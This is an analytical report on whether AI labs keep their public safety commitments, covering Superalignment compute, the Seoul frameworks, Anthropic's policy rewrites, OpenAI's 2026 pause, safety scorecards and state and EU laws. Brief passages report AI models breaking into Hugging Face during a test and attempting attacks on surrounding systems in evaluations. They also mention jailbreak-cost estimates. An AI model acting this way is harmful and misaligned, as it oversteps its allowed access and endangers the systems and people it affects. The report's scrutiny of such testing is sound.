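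The table applies the tests to a sentence from *The Coming Wave*, quoted in *AI's Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology, and to a provision of OpenAI's safety framework. Under that provision, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's risks and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership can override it, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026.

| Test | "It's time for an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety." | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
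|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | Partly: the roles are clear, but the risk thresholds are hard to measure |
| Dated | No | Yes, in effect: the review comes before a release |
| Funded | No | Not by this provision |
| Assigned to a named person | No | Partly: leadership has the final decision |
| Checkable by outsiders | No | Only if OpenAI publishes the group's advice |
| Costly to abandon | No | Barely: overriding the group doesn't break the framework |

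The sentence from the book fails every test, though applying them is a little unfair to Suleyman, because he was recommending a policy to society rather than making a promise for Inflection. He also proposed a law requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Inflection could have adopted such a minimum without waiting for a law, and that promise would have been specific and funded.

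The original Apollo programme shows that a speech can do much better. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The goal was specific and dated, and the public could eventually see on television whether it had been met. Congress then funded it, raising NASA's budget to more than 4% of federal spending. In their review of the book, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs objected that AI safety is a much messier problem than a Moon landing. That makes success harder to define for the whole field, but a company can still make a specific, dated promise, such as having 20 testers in place by March.

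OpenAI's provision is better because it describes a procedure that the company can follow or break. Its main weakness is that the company's leaders can overrule the safety group. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power, but someone has to settle disputes between cautious reviewers and the people who want to launch. A less drastic change would be to require OpenAI to tell an outside assessor within a week whenever its leaders overrule the group. The leaders would keep the final decision but face outside scrutiny when they used it to overrule the group.

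The six tests don't deserve equal weight. If outsiders can't check a commitment, a lab can usually abandon it without consequences, so a commitment that fails the fifth test tends to fail the sixth as well. A lab can also increase the consequences of breaking a promise and then rewrite the promise, as four leading labs did when they weakened their pledges to pause. And a commitment can pass every test and still be inadequate. For example, a lab could promise to employ exactly two safety staff until 2030, name them, pay them in advance and let an auditor verify that they work there.

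Failing the tests doesn't prove that a lab is careless either. Auditors and deposits cost money that a start-up may not have, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses the possibility that even well-meaning companies can't afford better practices while their competitors ignore them. A company of 40 people could name the person in charge of safety and publish the size of its safety team at almost no cost, so failing to do that is stronger evidence of carelessness than failing to put down a $50 million deposit.

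### What words can do

A reader should discount a lab's public account of its safety work, but not ignore it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models a speaker who suffers some harm from lying, such as guilt or a damaged reputation. In the model, almost everyone exaggerates, but their words still carry some information. By this reasoning, a leader who claims to have a large safety team may have a medium-sized one, and is less likely to have none.

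How much reputation restrains a lab depends on who would object to a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it. Customers and investors may be just as forgiving when a lab drops a safety promise and releases a better product. Employees are more likely to object, especially those who joined because of the promise.

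A leader's words are also most believable in recruitment. A careless lab wants regulators to think it is cautious, but it has less reason to attract cautious staff, who may oppose its launches or describe its failings to journalists. This resembles the version of Sally's story in which she has no reason to lie, though imperfectly, since a careless lab may want a brilliant engineer badly enough to put up with her objections. Still, a leader who talks constantly about safety will probably end up with more employees who care about it, and they can make it harder for the lab to back away from safety later.

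Public promises also give critics a standard that the company has already accepted. Brundage and colleagues saw this as a real benefit of codes of ethics, though they considered such codes far from sufficient. The White House commitments, which Inflection and 14 other companies had signed by the end of 2023, include a promise to empower internal trust and safety teams, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). That promise has no number, budget or deadline attached, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken it. But a journalist can ask any of the 15 companies which launches its safety team has delayed, and the company can't easily call the question unreasonable.

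Suleyman wrote in *The Coming Wave* that safety measures are unlikely to do much good unless someone can check that they work, according to the review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He admitted that Inflection's alignment work did not yet meet that standard.

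## Have labs kept their safety commitments?

AI companies have made enough public safety promises since 2023 that outsiders can check some of them against what the companies did. Nearly all of the promises were voluntary, and companies rewrote several before a situation arose that would have tested them.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, committed the company to spending "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on work to control AI much smarter than people.

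OpenAI closed the team ten months later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for *Fortune* that the team never received close to that amount. About six people familiar with its work told him that it got far less in OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of them said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to secure chips for the team, voted to fire Altman and then stopped directing the team. One source said the team was short of chips from the start.

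All of these people were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs or shares, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back equity from former staff who criticised it. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The wording makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team could have been due 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team which it would get. On the last reading, 1–2% in the first year was on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide the rest. Probably few people who read the announcement understood it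 that way.

"Secured to date" also fixed the size of the promise in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, every 100 units it had in 2023 had become about 1,560 by July 2026, and the 20 promised units were only 1.3% of that. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on alignment rather than to the Superalignment team, and expected many teams to contribute. It may well have used 20 units on alignment by now without ever giving the Superalignment team what its members expected, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes how it has used its compute.

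### The White House commitments

The eight commitments that Inflection and other companies made to the White House in 2023 had no deadline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Apple was included, though it had joined in July of that year.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole group discussed the rest.

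On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and Inflection earned 37%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, while one passage in the results gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be correct, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so the average can't be higher than about 21% (5 × 66.7% ÷ 16). The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but their 92% average is inflated because half of them made no such models and got full marks anyway.

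A zero for security doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly. The scores measure how much of their conduct companies documented publicly, which is only partial evidence of whether they kept their commitments.

One indicator required a company to name a trust and safety team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed despite having the best overall score and far more safety staff. Most of Inflection's employees had left for Microsoft nine months before the study's cut-off, but the company passed because its documents described safety assessments before launch and a team with the power to block malicious users. Those documents were decent evidence of how the company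 had designed its team in 2023, but not of who still worked there. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done to keep the commitments, all but Inflection replied.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

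The first promise was much easier to check than anything in the White House text, because a company either published a framework by the deadline or didn't. METR's 2025 list of developers with published frameworks has 12 companies, all Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so the promise required little of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline made a difference.

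xAI had only a draft by then. The draft covered unspecified future models, and the company said it would finish a revised version within three months. It published the final framework on 20 August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline.

METR's list omits the other eight signatories: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Inflection had a frontier safety policy from 2023, but METR did not count it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish full frameworks. It gave the same advice to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed the commitments at Seoul and so had not broken them.

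Mistral objected to the institute's approach. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its model weights are open, so the businesses that use them can build in the controls they need. That may justify a different kind of framework, but it doesn't explain having none, since Meta published one while releasing open weights.

### Safety reports that came late

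In April 2025 OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI also listed its deep research tool among the releases for which it had already published findings, although the tool's safety report had come out about three weeks after the first paying customers got access. A promise like this is easy to keep if the company decides which models are "frontier" and which date counts as the release.

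Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025. It published a short model card about three weeks later and said the March version had been experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card six weeks later, on the same day as its overdue framework.

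A lab that publishes its report late may still have run the tests, but people use the model for weeks before outsiders can look for gaps in the testing. A shortage of safety staff could plausibly explain the delay at xAI. Google had far more people, so its delay probably reflects how it chose to treat experimental releases.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop training or releasing models is potentially the most expensive one a lab can make. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary from the research organisation GovAI, quotes the old wording, in which Anthropic publicly ruled out training or releasing models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

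Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations now include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

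Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. This promise covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

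Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers thought, because the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict protections and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts with looser protections and will tighten them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

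Anthropic also changed its policy just as the policy was about to become harder to comply with. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had probably been working on the rewrite for months, and it still publishes risk reports that cover some of the same ground.

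OpenAI added its own condition in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company wrote "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These steps limit the clause, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

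Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model approached a threshold before the protections were ready, the company could either put development or deployment on hold or add other precautions. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's change is the hardest to interpret. In its earlier framework, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. In the next version, Meta says only that it will "implement the measures outlined" in a table. The omission alone is weak evidence of a retreat, since a table can include an instruction to stop just as clearly.

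The Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the new conditions on their pledges in their own documents, so the finding about those three doesn't depend on the institute's opinion. All four had promised at the Seoul summit not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't contain, and the Seoul text made no exception for what rivals might do.

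### The argument about less careful rivals

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) repeats this argument and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

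Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, no company could achieve some of the protections that the old policy might have required alone. Williams and Freund note that the policy had also created a bad incentive, because a lab that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny having crossed it.

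The argument about rivals is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so a lab that stops for two weeks while its rivals continue loses roughly half a point. A lab that stops for a year may fall a full generation behind. Anthropic's old promise set no time limit on a pause, so the company had reason to worry about a long one. But it could have promised to pause for a fixed period, and to publish its evidence and ask governments and rivals to act during that time.

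Every lab can also make the same argument about the others. If four labs would each pause only when the other three do, none of them pauses, even if all four would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's conditional promise is an attempt to solve this, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from this part of its promise. If there are four competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

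Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later became more favourable. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. That view is reasonable, though the old promise had some value even if it was doubtful, because breaking it openly would have attracted a lot of attention. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

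### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a frontier lab slowing down to its own disadvantage. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if no release is planned. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The table shows what happened as GPT-6 Astra approached that level.

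| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test; OpenAI then pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
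| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in, in which Astra played no part, rather than to a Critical rating. OpenAI later slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required once the company could not rule out that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did so more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Such a rule should take effect before confirmation if tests are slow or ambiguous.

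OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a sum. Staff had to check research workloads one by one before restarting them, and many of those involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. This figure is unrelated to the 20% it promised to Superalignment.

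According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the delay produced a safer model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 of the trick requests, so the release also depended on other layers of protection, such as classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, but OpenAI itself decided that the test results and protections were sufficient.

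OpenAI's motives for the pause may have been mixed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort but thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the risk of departures influenced the decision, the promise still held, in part because staff cared about it. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, so the rule that applied to Astra may not apply to its successors.

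Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need one for its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had long been the more cautious of the two in public. A lab with better safeguards would have less reason to pause, so the contrast doesn't show which lab was safer that month.

Axios also reports that both labs have slowed some releases or offered models to selected partners first. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Restricting access costs a lab some sales, but it also lets the lab find faults before most customers do. It is therefore weaker evidence that a lab will make sacrifices for safety than stopping a training run would be.

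### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic kept a different kind of expensive promise. Its policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The company built classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, and turned the protections on although it wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable.

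Anthropic also made the promise slightly easier to keep. On 14 May, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The reasoning is plausible, but a lab that can change a standard days before it applies has a lot of control over whether the lab meets it.

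Smaller lapses followed the same pattern. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit. It disclosed the delay itself and then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. Outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed the delay, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour.

### What the kept promises have in common

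The promises that held mostly had a definite trigger or date. This table compares seven of them.

| Promise | Definite trigger or date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for alignment | No, only a four-year period | Superalignment got far less |
| White House: empower trust and safety teams | No | 2 of 16 companies could show it |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Yes | 12 of 20 published, at least one of them late |
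| OpenAI: safety findings with each frontier release | Yes, but OpenAI defines "frontier" | Disputed |
| Anthropic: no training or release without adequate safeguards | Yes, but hard to measure | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed them |
| OpenAI: safeguards while developing a Critical model | Yes | Kept, by OpenAI's account |

If the Seoul frameworks count as kept, labs kept three of the seven promises, and all three are among the five with a trigger or date. This is weak evidence that triggers or dates help, because if they made no difference, the three kept promises would still all fall among those five 29% of the time (10 of the 35 ways to choose three promises from seven). The result also depends on which promises were chosen and on counting 12 frameworks out of 20 as a success. And companies are more likely to publicise a promise they kept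 than one they dropped.

Whether a lab keeps a safety commitment probably depends more on how much it must give up than on what triggers the commitment. A lab can publish a framework, switch on classifiers or rebuild a research environment and then carry on with its plans. Superalignment would have competed with OpenAI's products for chips every quarter for four years, and Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading labs during an open-ended pause. No lab has yet kept a safety promise that required it to give up nearly as much.

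The two expensive promises that labs kept also required a lot of staff. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts from the new monitoring system go to the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one person ready for that at all hours takes about five employees. xAI's safety team had two or three people in 2025, too few to keep such a promise even if the company's leaders had sincerely made it.

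## What can outsiders find out about a lab?

The main evidence that OpenAI kept its most expensive promise is the company's own account. Outsiders have some ways to check such accounts. Several organisations grade the labs or test their models, new laws require labs to publish documents, and since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have had agreements to work inside two of the labs.

### The AI Safety Index

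The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

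Each expert read the evidence for a domain and gave every company a single letter grade for it, weighing the indicators as they saw fit rather than scoring them one by one. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and about 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus). It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 |
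|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its table. The table's grade is more consistent, because OpenAI scored just below 2.3, the value of a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+, but would also raise Anthropic to a B−.

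Small differences in these scores mean very little. If one expert raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter in a domain that all seven experts graded, its overall score would rise by 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024, which would be enough for a C+. Not every expert graded every domain, so one person's opinion often counted for more. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed. But the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than two points, and one expert couldn't plausibly close it by changing their grades.

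The experts had considerable discretion in grading governance. Alibaba Cloud received a D− and Z.ai an F, although the evidence included retaliation against an Alibaba Cloud employee who reported a sexual assault and there was no reported case of retaliation at Z.ai. Neither company had published a whistleblowing policy. Some reviewers thought there was too little to evaluate at companies like Z.ai, while others counted the lack of reported incidents in their favour. Readers can't tell whether Alibaba Cloud earned its slightly better grade on other governance indicators.

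### What the index can't measure

The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't tell how much labs spend on protecting their model weights, because labs rarely disclose it.

The answers to its survey are hard to compare or verify. Google DeepMind said it had implemented its safety framework "fully", Anthropic and Meta said "substantially", and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI could have done less than the others, or it could have a stricter idea of "fully". Z.ai reported that it had every listed element of an emergency response plan, including a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock would take about five people, or up to half of the "10+" safety staff it reported. Having people on call at home would take less staff time, but nobody outside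 the company can see the roster.

Companies that disclose more also give reviewers more to reward. The highest grade in the index is Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. A secretive lab with good internal practices would get low grades, though it would also be asking the public to trust it without evidence.

The index's most direct finding about staff is that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, so reviewers had only public information. Public information alone would be a weak basis for concluding that xAI had no real team, but The Washington Post's report that the team had two or three people for most of 2025 makes the conclusion much more credible for that year. xAI advertised safety jobs after the Grok scandal, but the index doesn't show how many it had filled by June.

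The publisher has interests too. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes the institute as a think tank, but the institute also campaigns. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighed all ten equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, too little to change a company's result much.

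The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, and no company got above a D+ for it. Someone worried mainly about fraud or deepfakes might reasonably leave it out. Judging by the published letters, that would hardly change the order of the companies, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores are only 0.01 apart. So the ranking depends little on the institute's view of extinction risk, although the low overall scores partly depend on it.

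None of the 37 indicators measures the number of safety staff. The survey included a question about this, but only Z.ai gave a figure. The closest indicator tracks published safety research, so a lab could halve its safety team and keep its score on that indicator for a while if the remaining staff kept publishing papers.

### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI updated the ratings in July 2026. They are narrower than the AI Safety Index but more precise about what a good framework should contain, such as measurable limits on risk and a clear owner for each risk. Because the ratings assess documents, a company with two safety staff could score well by hiring a consultant to write a framework that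 it lacks the staff to carry out.

The two scorecards are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators and evidence for safety frameworks from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. For safety research, it built on AI Lab Watch, a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman. If SaferAI overlooked a document, both scorecards could omit it, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

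Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and his other project, AI Safety Claims, two weeks earlier. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its pause commitment and OpenAI has closed or reorganised several safety teams, so both projects are now mainly useful as a historical record.

Newer scorecards test models instead of grading companies. They don't rely on companies' disclosures, since anyone with access to a model can try to make it misbehave. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four frontier models under identical conditions. The testers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts, while the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were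 each under $300.

Judging by the result for Gemini, a large safety team doesn't guarantee strong safeguards on every model. Google has far more safety staff than xAI had in 2025, but it may have given other work priority, or accepted weaker protection so that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

On 1 December, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well just by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own. The next day, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which models with downloadable weights did worst.

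These tests give better evidence about a released product than any headcount, but outsiders can learn much less from them about the lab. A strong result could come from 50 engineers or five good ones, and it doesn't show whether anyone is monitoring the more capable models the lab uses internally.

### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties would not have applied to Inflection AI in 2023, because a 90-day training run on its planned cluster would have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and its revenue was far below $500 million.

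California's law has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

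Two other provisions help outsiders check promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't drop a commitment without disclosing the change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim about the size of a safety team could break this rule if it misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The rule discourages such claims, but a company can still choose not to discuss the team's size.

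The framework must describe "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, which is the closest these provisions come to covering staffing. They don't require a developer to publish how many safety staff it has, their budget or computing power, or who is in charge. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency, and another by the California Legislature noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

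New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle much the same subjects. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Each large developer must also tell the state who its main owners are and name three contacts. The contacts answer government inquiries but needn't have any authority over safety, and the state will not publish their details.

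New York's law has no staffing requirement either, but it lets a new state office consider further reporting and publication rules. The office could plausibly ask developers for the number of safety staff without a new law. The differences between existing counts suggest that this would improve transparency, though a developer might object that a headcount does little for it.

Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the requirements for frameworks and audits start a year later.

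These details of the audit come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

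The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could therefore report that a lab has appointed a head of safety without giving them the power to delay a launch. It could also conclude that two people are too few to carry out the framework, though the text doesn't require it to count them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

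These audits check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass easily. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry most developers more than the fine.

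Employees may sometimes be a better source than the audit. The Illinois text bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections could help someone in the position of Devin Kim, who alleges that xAI fired him over safety warnings, if the warnings concerned catastrophic risk. Sexual deepfakes would not normally qualify, because the law's definition requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

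### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's rules come closest to addressing safety staff directly. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and low enough to have covered Inflection's planned run. Companies can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, and when it came out, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

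That chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It separates the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who check the work of both, much like the three lines of defence in banking. Management must give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter also requires qualified evaluation teams with enough time for their tests.

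This is a far better description of safety capacity than anything in the state laws. But "appropriate" doesn't specify a number of people, so the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, would have to argue that a particular lab had too few. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office receives the full framework and the reports on each model, but the public gets summaries at most, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

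The table compares what the four texts require.

| | Number of safety staff | Money and computing power | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Only "internal governance practices" |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Three contacts for inquiries, not made public |
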